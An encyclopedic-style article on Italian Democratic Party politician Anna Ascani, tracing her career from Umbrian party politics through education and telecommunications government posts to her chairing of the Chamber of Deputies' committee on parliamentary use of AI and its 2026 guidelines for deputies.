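# Anna Ascani: political career and work on artificial intelligence

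## Education and rise in the Democratic Party, 2006 to 2019

Anna Ascani (born 17 October 1987 in Città di Castello, Umbria) is an Italian politician of the Democratic Party (Partito Democratico, PD), the country's main centre-left party. She has sat in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Parliament, since 2013 and has been one of its vice-presidents since October 2022. She is known in AI policy for chairing the committee that studies and regulates the Chamber's own use of AI, and for proposing bills on AI, including one on election deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that pass for real records). Her earlier career had little to do with AI. She was active in party politics in Umbria, sat on the parliamentary committee for schools and culture, and held government posts at the education ministry and then the economic development ministry.

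The Italian Parliament has two houses, the Chamber and the Senate, with almost identical powers. A bill becomes law only when both have passed the same text, and a government needs the confidence of both. The Chamber had 630 members when Ascani entered it and has had 400 since the 2022 election. Standing committees, each with its own subject, do most of the detailed work on bills.

The PD formed in 2007, when the main successor to the Communist Party merged with the Margherita ("Daisy"), a centrist party to which Ascani belonged. Members and sympathisers can both vote in the primary to elect the PD's leader, who is called the secretary. Organised factions (*correnti*) in the party gather around leading figures and bargain for places on election lists and in the governing bodies. Much of the argument about Ascani's rise concerns which of these figures she supported and when.

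### Umbria and the primary of 2012

Ascani earned a first degree in philosophy at the University of Perugia in 2009 and a master's degree at the University of Trento in 2012. According to *Anna Ascani*, a profile from Luiss, the Rome university where she later took her doctorate, she stood for the town council of Città di Castello in 2006, at 18, on a civic list called Centro Democratico, and was the youngest candidate. She joined the regional secretariat of the Umbrian Democratic Party in 2008. In February 2011 the party's women's organisation in the region chose her as its spokesperson, and that November she organised a national forum of women in public administration in Orvieto.

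It is unclear whether Ascani ever held local office. A critical profile, Gli Stati Generali's *Anna Ascani, l’ex lettiana di ferro che oggi tratta per Renzi*, describes her as a former town councillor and regional councillor. Luiss mentions only a candidacy in 2006, as does *Anna Ascani*, a short biography from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Such biographies rarely leave out an election their subject won, so she probably stood but did not serve.

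Ascani reached Parliament through a party primary on 29 December 2012. Under the electoral law of the time, voters chose a party, and the party alone decided which candidates were on its list and in what order. In response to complaints about these closed lists, the PD let its supporters vote on many of the candidates first. Ascani received 5,463 votes in the province of Perugia, placing third overall and first among the women, according to Luiss. The Atlantic Council's statement that she "won the primary election" is therefore imprecise, though she did place high enough to earn a good position on the list.

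### The elections of 2013 and 2018

Italy voted on 24 and 25 February 2013. According to the official results (Camera dei deputati, 2015), the PD won 168,726 of Umbria's 525,947 valid votes and five of the region's nine seats. Ascani is fourth on the list of the five PD deputies elected there.

Ascani, in fourth place in Umbria, would probably have missed out on a seat without the national majority bonus. The PD's 32 per cent of the Umbrian vote was worth about three of the region's nine seats, and the bonus added two more. Nationally, the centre-left coalition under Pier Luigi Bersani finished some 126,000 votes ahead of Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right, out of 34 million cast. A proportional count gave the coalition 192 of the 617 seats at stake on the mainland and islands, and the law raised this to 340.

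Ascani won her seat in the Chamber outright and held it from the first sitting on 15 March 2013. ANCE's *Riunione delle nuove Camere* (2013), a notice issued by the Italian builders' association a few days earlier, gave that date for the new Parliament's first meeting. Some online biographies date her membership from 25 March, but the Chamber's own records do not support this. A deputy can join after the first sitting only by replacing someone who has left. The results volume lists every replacement up to March 2015 with its date, and Ascani is not among them. No replacement falls on 25 March, and none of Umbria's original nine deputies had given up a seat.

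Ascani was elected to the Chamber of Deputies for a second time at the general election of 4 March 2018, when she headed the PD's list in Umbria. According to *Anna Ascani*, her entry in the Chamber's historical portal, the electoral office declared her elected from the proportional list on 19 March, four days before the new legislature opened. That term lasted until 12 October 2022.

### Work on schools and culture

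In her first legislature Ascani sat on the Chamber's seventh committee, which handles culture, science and education. She became leader of the PD's group there, according to *Anna Ascani*, a speaker's biography from the Council for the United States and Italy (Consiusa). She also chaired a cross-party group of young parliamentarians and promoted the first European Forum of Young Deputies, which met in Brussels in December 2013. *Forbes* put her on its 2016 list of thirty people under thirty in European politics. In July 2017 she joined the PD's national executive as head of its culture department.

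These outlines list her offices but give little idea of what she did in them. The fullest, from Luiss, names no bill or amendment of hers. The most concrete task on record comes from her critics at Gli Stati Generali, who write that Matteo Renzi, then prime minister, sent her to mediate with teachers over schools. This was most likely the dispute over his school reform, which became law in July 2015 after a national teachers' strike. If so, he trusted a 27-year-old deputy to mediate over one of his government's most unpopular measures.

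Ascani also belonged to the Italian delegation to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), the human-rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union. The assembly's members come from national parliaments and serve as full representatives or substitutes. Biographies from Luiss and the Atlantic Council date her membership from 2014, but PACE's register, *Ms Anna Ascani*, lists her as a substitute from 28 June 2013, a full representative from September 2015 to October 2017, and a substitute again until 3 September 2018. The 2014 date may refer to January of that year, when she joined the assembly's Socialist Group after seven months outside any group. Her committee work in the assembly matched her work in Rome, covering culture, science, education and media, apart from a few months as an alternate on legal affairs and human rights.

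### Accountability and a "fragile generation"

Ascani's thesis at Trento was titled "Accountability: the virtue of democratic politics", according to *Anna Ascani*, a profile from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Città Nuova published the thesis in 2014 as her first book.

She set out its argument that year in *Come nascono le idee* (Meazzini, 2014), an interview with the publisher's magazine. She argues that the bond between voters and those they elect has broken, and that representation can recover only if politicians answer for what they do. She draws on ancient models and on the English-speaking world, above all American history. She told the magazine that Americans widely expect representatives to act in the voters' interest and to account for what they did, failed to do or did badly during their term. Italian has no exact word for this, so the title keeps the English one. *Oggi più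 di allora* (2015), a later notice from Città Nuova, divides the relation into three mechanisms. Roughly, citizens can ask for an account (demand), those in power must give reasons (justification), and someone can check on them (control).

In the interview with Meazzini, Ascani called accountability "not a magic wand" and said that achieving it in Italy would start with the electoral system. She saw the alternative as a victory for anti-democratic populism. She had herself entered Parliament on a closed list with the help of a majority bonus, two features of the electoral law that the Constitutional Court struck down in January 2014. Both accounts of the book come from its publisher, so they are good evidence of what Ascani meant to argue but no evidence of how well the argument holds.

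She returned to the subject in a doctorate in politics at Luiss. She defended her thesis on 13 June 2024, according to Luiss' *Recently Defended PhDs*, and other biographies give the same year. Going by its title, the thesis deals with how international actors have influenced Italian schooling and what that has meant for accountability. It thus combined the theme of her first book with the policy area in which she had spent most of her career. She finished it after her time at the education ministry.

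The second book, *Senza maestri* ("Without teachers"; Ascani, 2019), is more personal in tone. It is about Italians born in the 1980s, who grew up after the fall of the ideologies and the mass parties and, in Ascani's view, had nobody to guide them. Older Italians have called them spoiled, choosy and lazy, but she prefers "fragile". She builds the 126-page book around the lives of five young people and Albert Camus's reading of the myth of Sisyphus, the man condemned to push a rock uphill for ever. Other writers on this generation had stressed insecure work, while Ascani focuses on vulnerability as part of being human. She believes people have a right to be vulnerable and that politics should protect it.

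Part of her explanation concerns technology. *Ascani, Aprea e la rivoluzione tecnologica* (Lanza, 2020) reprinted a statement in which she said that her generation had moved from the old information technologies to the new ones without adults to guide it, and that this had made it more fragile. She added that she had looked for ordinary stories, not exceptional ones. Five chosen lives cannot establish a claim about a whole generation, though they can illustrate it, so the book, which has a preface by Renzi, is best read as a political essay.

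### From Letta to Renzi, and the choice to stay

Ascani first supported Enrico Letta, a moderate from the party's Christian Democratic side, in the PD's founding primary of 2007. Letta became prime minister in April 2013, a few weeks after she entered the Chamber. Renzi, then mayor of Florence, won the party secretaryship that December, and in February 2014 he forced Letta out and replaced him as prime minister. Ascani eventually sided with Renzi and backed him again in the 2017 leadership primary.

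Her critics see this as calculated. Gli Stati Generali portrays a gifted newcomer who at first kept her distance from Renzi's young circle and regarded Letta as the best prime minister Italy could have. After Letta's fall, according to the paper, she wandered the Chamber's lobby for weeks almost alone, one of a group of deputies who no longer had any influence, and decided she needed a new strategy. In this account, she sided with Renzi after the PD won more than 40 per cent at the European elections of May 2014, and he rewarded her with the schools brief.

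The sequence is plausible, but the only evidence for the motive is impressions from the lobby and one public statement, in which Ascani called the European result extraordinary and said it showed the difference between a popular party and a populist movement. Almost any PD deputy would have said as much that week. The remark also fits what she was saying about populism in interviews on her book, so conviction explains it about as well as ambition does. The dates are also in doubt. According to other accounts, she already supported Renzi in the December 2013 primary, when Letta was still prime minister and a vote for Renzi as party secretary was not yet a vote against Letta. If they are right, she did not wait to see who would win. The critics have better evidence that she benefited, since her standing in the party did grow under Renzi.

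Renzi resigned as secretary after the PD's heavy defeat in March 2018. In the following months, a report circulated that he wanted Ascani to succeed him. She immediately denied it and called it fake news, according to the online newspaper Blitz Quotidiano. That December she entered the leadership race as the second name on a ticket with Roberto Giachetti, a Roman deputy close to Renzi, who was the candidate for secretary. Their faction was called Always Forward (Sempre Avanti). They came third in the March 2019 primary with about 12 per cent of the vote. Nicola Zingaretti, the president of the Lazio region, won with roughly two thirds.

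Despite Ascani's defeat, the party assembly that proclaimed Zingaretti secretary on 17 March 2019 also made her a vice-president of the party, together with Debora Serracchiani. Vice-presidents rank below the party's president, who chairs the assembly, and are not deputies to the secretary.

In September 2019 the PD entered a coalition government with the Five Star Movement, a populist party it had long opposed, and Ascani became deputy minister of education. Within days Renzi, who had done much to bring about the coalition, left the PD to found his own party, Italia Viva. According to Blitz Quotidiano, he said he wanted to bring joy back to politics and that the PD belonged to a twentieth-century model. Giachetti and nearly everyone else in Always Forward went with him, but Ascani stayed in the PD.

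Ascani gave her own account in a Facebook post on what she described as her first working day at the ministry. In the passages that Blitz Quotidiano reprinted, she regretted the split and wrote that she had thought hard about it and cried. At the end of the month she launched Democratic Energy (Energia Democratica), a liberal and centrist faction for those who had made the same choice, and said that their energy was now more valuable to the party than ever.

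Ascani may have stayed in the PD partly to protect her new party vice-presidency, which she could hardly have kept after leaving. Her new government post was a weaker reason to stay. Utopia's *Special Report Italia Viva* (2019), a briefing from a public-affairs firm, includes the serving agriculture minister, Teresa Bellanova, among the new party's people, so leaving the PD did not by itself remove anyone from government. Staying also separated Ascani from nearly all her closest allies, and she had to rebuild a faction from what remained. She held the vice-presidency until 12 March 2023. Enrico Letta was party secretary for the last two of those years.

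## Government posts in education and economic development, 2019 to 2022

Ascani served in two governments between September 2019 and October 2022, first as deputy minister (*viceministro*) of education under Giuseppe Conte and then as undersecretary at the Ministry of Economic Development under Mario Draghi. The titles are easy to mix up because every deputy minister in Italy is also an undersecretary.

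A minister heads a ministry, votes in the cabinet and is politically responsible for what the ministry does. Undersecretaries assist the minister. Under *L. 23 agosto 1988 n. 400* (1988), the law on the organisation of the government, they carry out tasks the minister delegates to them in a published decree. They can also speak for the government and answer questions in Parliament, following the minister's directives.

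Parliament added the title of deputy minister in 2001. The bill, Senato della Repubblica's *Norme in materia di disciplina dell'attività di Governo* (2001), let up to ten undersecretaries hold it if their delegated powers covered at least one whole department of a ministry or several of its directorates. According to an article in Forum Costituzionale, a constitutional law journal, a minister can delegate just as much to an ordinary undersecretary. The cabinet also approves a deputy minister's delegation, so the title indicates political rank more than power.

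Ascani held the higher title of deputy minister only at education. Her biographies date it from 13 September 2019, but she may have received it later. Camera dei deputati's *II Governo Conte* (2019), a directory from that November, includes her among the undersecretaries appointed on 13 September, and its list of the government gives nobody the title of deputy minister. For the Draghi government, ANCE's *Consiglio dei ministri n. 3 del 24 febbraio 2021* (2021) names Gilberto Pichetto Fratin and Alessandra Todde as deputy ministers at economic development and lists Ascani after them without the title.

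### School buildings and the pandemic

The first minister Ascani served under, Lorenzo Fioramonti of the Five Star Movement, resigned in December 2019 because he thought the budget gave too little to education. *Decreto legge 9 gennaio 2020 n. 1* (2020) then split his ministry into one for schools and one for universities and research. Ascani stayed at the schools ministry under Lucia Azzolina, also of Five Star, who had previously served alongside her as an undersecretary.

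Her particular responsibility was school buildings, according to Luiss. Italian municipalities own most of the buildings for younger pupils, while provinces and metropolitan cities look after upper secondary schools. The ministry mainly provides funding and rules. Both became urgent after the government closed all the country's schools on 5 March 2020, because reopening in September depended partly on having enough space to keep pupils apart.

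In July 2020 the ministry made €855 million available to provinces and metropolitan cities for major maintenance and energy saving in upper secondary schools, according to *Scuole, in arrivo 855 milioni per la manutenzione straordinaria degli istituti superiori* (2020), a notice from the local builders' association, ANCE Reggio Calabria. The ministry also published a list of the local authorities that would receive money for lighter works. In early August it provided another €320 million, announced in April, for 211 schools and €30 million for urgent repairs, according to the association's *Scuole, in arrivo 320 milioni di euro per gli edifici* (2020).

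These sums total about €1.2 billion in one summer. Azzolina signed the decrees for the two large sums, so Ascani's share of the credit is hard to determine. The figures are allocations, so they do not show how much work builders had finished when the pupils came back.

In spring 2020 the government issued an emergency school decree, which Parliament had to convert into law by 7 June. Ascani explained the Senate's changes to it in a Facebook post, which Blitz Quotidiano quoted at length in *Decreto Scuola, re-iscrizione disabili e giudizi al posto dei voti alle elementari*. The change closest to her brief gave mayors and the heads of provinces and metropolitan cities the powers of special commissioners for school works until the end of 2020. Special commissioners can skip some steps of public procurement law. Critics object that those steps protect competition and make corruption harder. Ascani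 defended the powers as a quick and effective tool that the health emergency justified. She said that the request had come up in the steering group on school buildings and that the government had failed to get it into an earlier decree.

The changes also let families of disabled pupils ask for their child to repeat the year to recover what they had missed during the closures, with the school making the decision. From the 2020/21 school year, primary schools would replace marks out of ten with written judgements, which Ascani presented as part of a child's development. In 2024 a right-wing government brought back short grades such as "good" and "sufficient", arguing that parents found the written judgements hard to understand.

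The most disputed part of the decree was about hiring. Teachers with 36 months of service on temporary contracts were to compete for permanent posts in a reserved exam, which the ministry had planned to hold as a quiz that summer. The unions and many in Ascani's party, the PD, wanted to hire them on qualifications and experience instead, given the pandemic, but her minister, Azzolina, insisted on an exam.

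The coalition's compromise kept the exam but moved it into the school year and replaced the quiz with open questions. Successful candidates would have their contracts backdated for legal purposes. Ascani wrote that the work so far "goes in the right direction" and mentioned a new forum to plan regular training routes into teaching. The government put the decree to a confidence vote in the Senate, so the opposition could not amend it on the floor. The exam began in October 2020, during the second wave of infections, and the government suspended it about two weeks later.

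### The telecommunications brief

Conte's government fell in early 2021, after Renzi withdrew his party's ministers. Draghi then formed a national unity government with almost every party. Ascani took up her post at the economic development ministry on 1 March, according to a speaker's biography from 5G Italy, a telecommunications conference. Her minister was Giancarlo Giorgetti of the League, a right-wing party that the PD had long opposed.

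Giorgetti did not define her powers until 9 April. His decree, published in Gazzetta Ufficiale (2021), the state's official journal, made her responsible for telecommunications, ultra-fast broadband, digital policy and the ministry's part in the interministerial committee for the digital transition. She was also to supervise and promote cooperatives and to oversee "emerging technologies", especially those used in communications. She also dealt with Infratel Italia, the public company that builds and finances broadband networks, and with the Fondazione Ugo Bordoni, a research foundation that advises the ministry.

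Ascani's brief was wide, but Giorgetti kept legislation, plans, priorities, budgets and appointments for himself, and he could take back individual decisions. Confindustria Radio Tv (2021), the broadcasters' association, noticed the division at once and said it was ready to deal with either of them. Ascani also had to work alongside Vittorio Colao, the minister for innovation, who led the government's digital strategy from a separate department.

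Her most developed argument from this period concerns submarine cables. In *L'industria dei cavi sottomarini*, a speech to a seminar in Rome in October 2021, she said that these cables carry 99 per cent of data exchanges and that Europe was largely absent from the industry. American technology companies were building more of their own cables to link data centres, while China was following a different strategy. Without a plan, she argued, Europe could only choose between the American and Chinese approaches. She did not expect the European Union to replace private companies, but thought it could set common rules and help European consortia form. She saw an opportunity for Italy in Blue-Raman, a planned cable from Europe to India that would pass through Israel and avoid the Suez Canal. She was more hopeful about data security, where she believed Europe could lead, although it had done little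 so far.

### Public money for broadband and 5G

The largest project in her area was Italia a 1 Giga ("Italy at 1 gigabit"), a plan to subsidise fast fixed connections. Telecommunications companies invest first in densely populated areas and may never reach places where returns are low. Italy decided to pay part of the cost in those places with money from its recovery plan, the EU-funded investment programme that followed the pandemic. The government set aside about €3.8 billion for Italia a 1 Giga, out of about €6.7 billion for ultra-fast networks, according to the tender document, *Bando Italia 1 Giga* (2022).

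The interministerial committee approved the strategy on 25 May 2021. Infratel then asked operators where they already planned to build, so that public money would not pay for networks the market would supply anyway. Under the plan, an area could qualify for subsidy if its connections would not reliably reach a download speed of 300 megabits per second.

In a December 2021 opinion, the competition authority warned that the intervention could affect competition without really improving the country's infrastructure (AGCM, 2021). It questioned the threshold, the choice of technologies, and the number and size of the lots into which Infratel would divide the work. It also suggested using leftover money to encourage people to subscribe. This was a serious point because households benefit little from a subsidised line if they don't order the service.

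Infratel published the tender on 15 January 2022, a few days after the European Commission allowed it to proceed before a final decision on state aid. The results are in Camera dei deputati (2025), a review of the recovery plan by the Chamber's research service. Infratel awarded 14 of the 15 lots on 24 May, for €3.39 billion, to TIM, the former state monopoly, and Open Fiber, a wholesale network company. TIM won the last lot, Trento and Bolzano, on 28 June for another €65 million. Two companies won all the lots, which lends some support to the authority's concern about them, although few others could have built networks on this scale.

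The speed of the process was an achievement. Infratel Italia's *Bilancio fine mandato* (2023) says the company took less than six months to award all its recovery-plan lots, including those for 5G, for nearly €6 billion. The Chamber's dates for the fixed network are consistent with this. The awards also helped Italy qualify for the second instalment of its recovery money.

When TIM, Open Fiber and the mast company Inwit signed the contracts on 29 July 2022, the office of Colao, the minister for technological innovation and digital transition, promised in a press release that about 7 million addresses would have fast internet by 2026. It also promised better 5G connections for more than 11,000 existing mobile sites and new sites in almost 1,400 areas. After the change of government, Alessio Butti, the new undersecretary for innovation, said that the plan's target of 8.5 million additional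 homes had been wrong. He added that the outgoing government had told the Commission it could not meet its earlier goals, according to Business24.

Butti belonged to a rival party and had reason to blame his predecessors for delays he would have to manage. However, he directed the criticism at Colao, who was also the minister present when the companies signed. Ascani was responsible for Infratel and the ministry's side of the plan. She deserves some of the credit for the quick tender, but Colao was mainly responsible for the targets.

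### The change of television standard

Italy also had to move its television channels out of the 700 MHz band, which mobile operators needed for 5G because signals at that frequency travel far and pass well through walls. Italian broadcasters, especially local ones, used the band heavily. More efficient encoding and, later, a new transmission standard called DVB-T2 would fit the channels into less spectrum. Viewers would get better pictures, but people with old sets would have to replace them or buy a decoder.

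The move had begun in January 2020, before Ascani arrived, and the government had already postponed some steps to make it more gradual. On 20 October 2021 a first group of national channels began switching to the newer encoding, and televisions that could not show high definition could no longer receive them. VareseNews (2021) reported that retuning was expected from January 2022 and the end of the old standard in January 2023.

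The government offered 20 per cent off a new television, up to €100, to anyone who scrapped an old one. The scheme opened on 23 August 2021, as Blitz Quotidiano's *Bonus tv, al via sconto del 20% fino a 100 euro* reported. According to Financialounge's *Bonus tv*, the government had set aside €250 million, which might not be enough for everybody. That would cover the full discount on 2.5 million sets.

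Broadcasters finished leaving the band on 30 June 2022, according to Lo Bianco and Papini (2023). That was the latest date EU rules allowed. The government achieved its main aim of freeing the frequencies for 5G, but Italy did not abandon the old television standard in January 2023 as planned.

Ascani's delegated responsibilities covered communications networks, but Giorgetti kept the option of assigning audiovisual matters separately. She still handled some questions about television: Senato della Repubblica's *Risposte scritte ad interrogazioni* (2021) includes her reply to senators about poor reception of Rai channels in the lower Valsugana, a valley in Trentino.

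### AI in her brief before October 2022

AI was a small part of Ascani's work in government, and there is little evidence that she shaped policy on it. The decree on her powers does not mention AI. The closest item it lists is "emerging technologies", and the main programme in that area began before her appointment. *Case delle Tecnologie Emergenti* (2025), a presentation by the Fondazione Ugo Bordoni, dates the programme to March 2019. The programme has since provided about €136 million and opened 13 centres where researchers and companies test uses of 5G and related technologies.

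On 30 April 2021, the day Italy presented its recovery plan in Brussels, Ascani told a conference that the plan would give AI "a serious push" while taking account of the risks, according to Eunews. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, nine days earlier. Ascani supported its approach, which she described as centred on people and their well-being but alert to possible dangers. She said AI was not really new but had become promising because of the amount of data now available. Her remarks were an early sign of the position she later took in Parliament, though she was also stating the government's line.

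In November 2021 the cabinet adopted a national AI programme for 2022 to 2024, which the ministries for universities, economic development and innovation had developed together. The announcement quotes the three ministers, including Giorgetti, who headed Ascani's ministry (Ministro per l'innovazione tecnologica e la transizione digitale, 2021). Ascani promoted the programme the following March in a video link to Expo 2020 in Dubai, where she called AI "a priority for the Italian government" and stressed that the programme tied its policies to sources of funding (ANSA, 2022).

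The most direct administrative link is a fund for AI, blockchain and the internet of things (everyday objects connected to a network). Parliament created it in the budget law for 2019, but the spending rules came only with the Ministero dello Sviluppo economico's *Decreto 6 dicembre 2021* (2022), which the minister issued jointly with the economy minister. The fund had €45 million, including €25 million for AI, and reserved 60 per cent of its resources for projects by small and medium-sized companies, according to the Camera di commercio di Lecce. The AI share was less than one per cent of the money set aside for Italia a 1 Giga.

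According to CSQA's *Mise, fondo per lo sviluppo di blockchain, IA e internet of things*, applicants had to write to an address at Infratel, so a company within Ascani's brief helped to run the fund. This links her to the fund but does not show that she designed it. Applications opened on 21 September 2022, almost four years after Parliament created the fund and four days before the general election.

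## Vice-President of the Chamber and chair of its committee on AI

The centre-right won the general election of September 2022 and the PD went into opposition, but Ascani kept her seat. On 19 October the new Chamber elected her as one of its four vice-presidents. The others were Fabio Rampelli of Brothers of Italy, the party of the incoming prime minister, Giorgia Meloni; Giorgio Mulè of Forza Italia; and Sergio Costa of the Five Star Movement. The opposition had about 40 per cent of the seats and took half of the vice-presidencies.

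The voting method favours such a split. Each deputy writes two names for the four posts, and the four candidates with the most votes win. The centre-right had about 237 of the 400 deputies, so it could cast 474 votes, or 158 each for three candidates. A united opposition could give two candidates 163 each, but the centrist parties Azione and Italia Viva, with 21 deputies between them, complained that the PD and Five Star had kept the opposition's two posts for themselves. Without their votes the majority could have taken a third post, so Ascani also owed her election to the custom of leaving two to the opposition.

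A vice-president stands in for the president of the Chamber, who in this legislature is Lorenzo Fontana of the League. The four vice-presidents take turns chairing sittings, giving deputies the floor, keeping order, putting texts to the vote and announcing the results. The role brings visibility but little influence over the content of laws, since the chair must apply the rules impartially. Vice-presidents also belong to the Bureau (Ufficio di Presidenza), which runs the Chamber as an institution and approves its budget. Ascani became responsible for AI through the Bureau.

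### The documentation committee

The Chamber's staff produce research dossiers on bills, comparisons with foreign law and statistics, and run a large website. The Supervisory Committee on Documentation Activities oversees this work for the Bureau. According to *Using Artificial Intelligence to support parliamentary work* (2024), the Chamber of Deputies' report on its AI inquiry, the committee draws up general guidelines for the offices that do the work, makes proposals and gives opinions on documentation, sets criteria for outside access to the material, and approves the publications plan.

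The committee had twelve members at the time of the report, six from the majority and six from the opposition, so Ascani could not have passed a text on opposition votes alone. One member was Roberto Giachetti, her running mate in the 2019 leadership race.

The Bureau assigns this kind of oversight to small committees, which its vice-presidents normally chair. Ascani therefore probably became chair because of her office more than any expertise in AI, although her digital brief in the Draghi government made her an obvious choice for this committee. The timing also mattered, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after her election, and much of a parliamentary research service's work is searching, summarising and drafting.

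Ascani's inquiry, which concerned how Parliament itself should use AI, was separate from the formal inquiries on AI that the Chamber's standing committees held, none of which she chaired. The labour committee's inquiry on generative AI and jobs, which concerned AI's effects on the economy, overlapped with hers. According to a dossier that the Senato, the upper house, issued for a conference in January 2026, the committee voted in September 2023 to hold the inquiry, heard witnesses from October 2023 to June 2024 and approved its conclusions in March 2025.

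### The inquiry of 2023 and 2024

The documentation committee worked from April 2023 to January 2024. One of its first witnesses was Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University. He suggested that AI assistants could offset some of the productivity Italy stands to lose as its working-age population shrinks. In October 2023 a delegation spent five days in Seattle and San Francisco, where it met executives of Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and researchers from Stanford University.

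The report summarises evidence from fourteen witnesses. Seven were academics or researchers, and seven worked for Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic. Trade unions, journalists, civil-liberties groups and the data protection authority are absent from the list. Ascani wrote in her introduction that the committee had chosen a method based on "openness and inclusiveness", with experts, academics and business. That fairly describes the witnesses, but half of them represented companies with an interest in selling AI to institutions or shaping the rules on it.

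Some of the academic evidence was cautious. Gianluca Misuraca, of the polytechnic universities of Madrid and Milan, expected AI to help legislators find earlier studies, simulate the effects of a policy and analyse citizens' comments. But he warned that inaccurate or biased systems could lead to unfair decisions, and that an AI project may not be worth the large amounts of money and staff it needs.

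The Chamber's staff first used AI in the 1990s, to classify parliamentary documents by subject, and later adopted speech recognition for the official record, machine translation for the website and live subtitles for broadcasts. The most recent tool sorted amendments into voting order. The committee surveyed other countries and found that many parliaments were still experimenting with generative AI, and that it was usually individual members who had tried it for drafting. Guidelines in the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore already included warnings to keep confidential information out of chatbots and to review their output. The Chamber included both points in its own guidelines more than two years later.

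In its conclusions, the committee called for timely regulation that did not favour any particular technology, and proposed bringing generative AI into the Chamber in three steps, each dependent on testing. First, staff would use it to prepare documentation. Deputies would then get tools for drafting bills and scrutinising the government, and finally citizens could ask about Parliament's work in ordinary language.

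The committee also set out eight principles, which it offered as proposals open to discussion. AI systems should be transparent, with their products clearly recognisable, and rely on sound data. People must stay in control and account for their decisions. Users need training, and the public should have a say in how Parliament adopts AI. The systems must be secure, serve the public interest and leave Parliament free of undue interference. These principles are hard to disagree with, partly because they set no error rate at which a tool would be unacceptable and make no office responsible for measuring errors. The committee followed the first principle in its own report by disclosing that it had used AI to prepare the lists of points on which the experts agreed and disagreed.

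Ascani has described her attitude to AI as "neither apocalyptic nor integrated". The phrase comes from Umberto Eco's 1964 book on mass culture, in which the "apocalyptic" see mass culture as the ruin of culture and the "integrated" accept it cheerfully. In her introduction to the report, she called AI one of the most promising technologies in all areas of society, warned against underestimating its risks and argued that parliaments have to deal with it because it affects how democratic representation works. According to Blitz quotidiano, when the committee presented the results, the politicians involved gave an assurance that AI would not replace people in writing laws.

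### The call for proposals

The committee quickly followed the report with a competition, whose rules are in the Camera dei deputati's *Manifestazione d’interesse per la raccolta di proposte per l’utilizzo dell’intelligenza artificiale generativa*. Postgraduate students, researchers, university centres and research bodies could apply between 14 February and 31 May 2024. Companies could not enter, which partly answers the concern about their weight in the hearings.

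The three categories matched the three steps in the report. For the first two, tools for staff and tools for deputies, applicants had to submit a working prototype and a way to measure its results. For the third, public access to the Chamber's work, they only had to submit an idea. The Chamber offered €10,000 for the winning prototype in each of the first two categories and €5,000 for the best idea. Every proposal had to respect the eight principles, data protection law and the AI Act, which the European Union was then about to adopt.

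A technical commission appointed by the committee awarded up to 24 points, with up to four for each of six criteria, and the committee itself awarded up to 12 for quality. Accuracy was one of the six criteria, so it counted for no more than the number of languages a tool supported or its ability to make charts and videos. This weighting fits poorly with the call, in which the committee described reliability and the containment of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) as essential for the first two categories. A tool could lose every point for accuracy and still score 32 out of 36. The committee could use its quality points to correct for this, but they were too few to guarantee it.

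### Norma, MSE and DepuChat

The committee chose three projects, and the Chamber presented them to the public on 9 July 2025, about a year after the date set for announcing the winners. The Chamber's technology department describes the projects in the Senato dossier.

Norma, a chatbot for the office that compiles statistics on legislation, grew out of LegisLab, a prototype from the Politecnico di Milano. A user can ask how many emergency decrees a government has issued, how long bills took to pass or how often a government used confidence votes. Norma replies with text, tables or charts and links to the relevant laws and bills. It covers the legislature that began in 2018 and the current one. The call had particularly emphasised foreign law and sources in several languages, neither of which Norma offers, but the committee had also invited tools for a single specialised field.

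MSE stands for *Macchina Scrittura Emendamenti*, or "amendment-writing machine". It developed from GEN-AI-4-LEX-B, a proposal by a consortium led by the University of Bologna that included Luiss, the National Research Council and the universities of Verona and Turin. An amendment has to follow set formulas, for instance "in article 3, paragraph 2, replace the words…". In the first part of MSE, the deputy supplies the content and the system puts it into the required form, with links to the law in force. The deputy can then sign and file the amendment digitally, and the older sorting tool groups it with similar ones. The second part is a chatbot that answers questions about a bill using the Chamber's dossiers and the papers that witnesses submitted to the committee examining it.

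DepuChat, from Roma Tre University and the University of Florence, answers citizens' questions about individual deputies, using official data on their speeches, bills, questions to the government, offices held and election details. Its developers designed it to resist attempts to draw it into other subjects, and it politely declines irrelevant questions.

As a safeguard, all three tools draw only on official documents and link to the sources in their answers. This makes them less likely to invent information than an open chatbot, but a language model can still misread a document or omit an important qualification. The links help careful users catch such errors, but a citizen who asks DepuChat about a deputy's record may well not check them.

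According to the technology department, deputies already use the amendment tool. Its account omits the number of users, the error rate and any comparison with the work of staff. This is a weakness in a programme that was meant to proceed by testing, especially since the committee's 2024 report put the accuracy of a comparable tool in the US House of Representatives at 90 per cent. The department concedes that the generative part of MSE is limited by current technology, and expects it to improve with better models and more use.

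If MSE makes amendments easier to write, deputies may table more of them, and oppositions in Italy already use large numbers of amendments to delay bills. The department argues that the tool removes repetitive, error-prone work and that well-formed amendments reach the debate sooner. Both effects are possible, and comparing the number of amendments before and after the tool's introduction would help to show which is larger.

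### The guidelines of 2026

The Chamber had adopted a code of conduct for generative AI in April 2024. It covers the institution's own experiments and requires risk analysis. It left open how deputies and their assistants should use the commercial chatbots available on any phone or computer, and the committee took up that problem in 2026.

Zazoom's *Camera dei Deputati* (2026), a notice on a news aggregator, said the committee would begin examining guidelines for deputies on 30 July. Three days later Radiocor's *AI*, a report from a financial news agency, quoted Ascani as saying that AI must be a support and must never "replace the judgement of those who use it". She said the aim was to spread a culture of responsible use and make people aware of the opportunities and risks. Radiocor also reported that the committee planned to adopt the text in September and to open a regularly updated information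 platform for deputies and their staff. Zazoom's *Camera* (2026) reported the adoption on 2 December, about two months later than planned.

Valledaostaglocal.it's *IA, arriva il vademecum per i deputati* (2026) lists five essential rules in the final version: keep human control, protect confidential information, verify sources, ensure transparency and use suitable tools. The August draft had only the first four.

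*IA alla Camera, cosa prevedono le linee guida all'utilizzo* (Briotti, 2026) gives the fullest account of the 56-page document, which the committee developed with universities and scientific experts. Under its guidelines, deputies should keep confidential data, drafts they have not yet tabled, political strategies and private negotiations out of chatbots, because the material could end up on foreign servers or be used to train commercial models. To guard against hallucinations and distortions, the document explains how to write precise requests and provides 18 control questions to use before, during and after a task.

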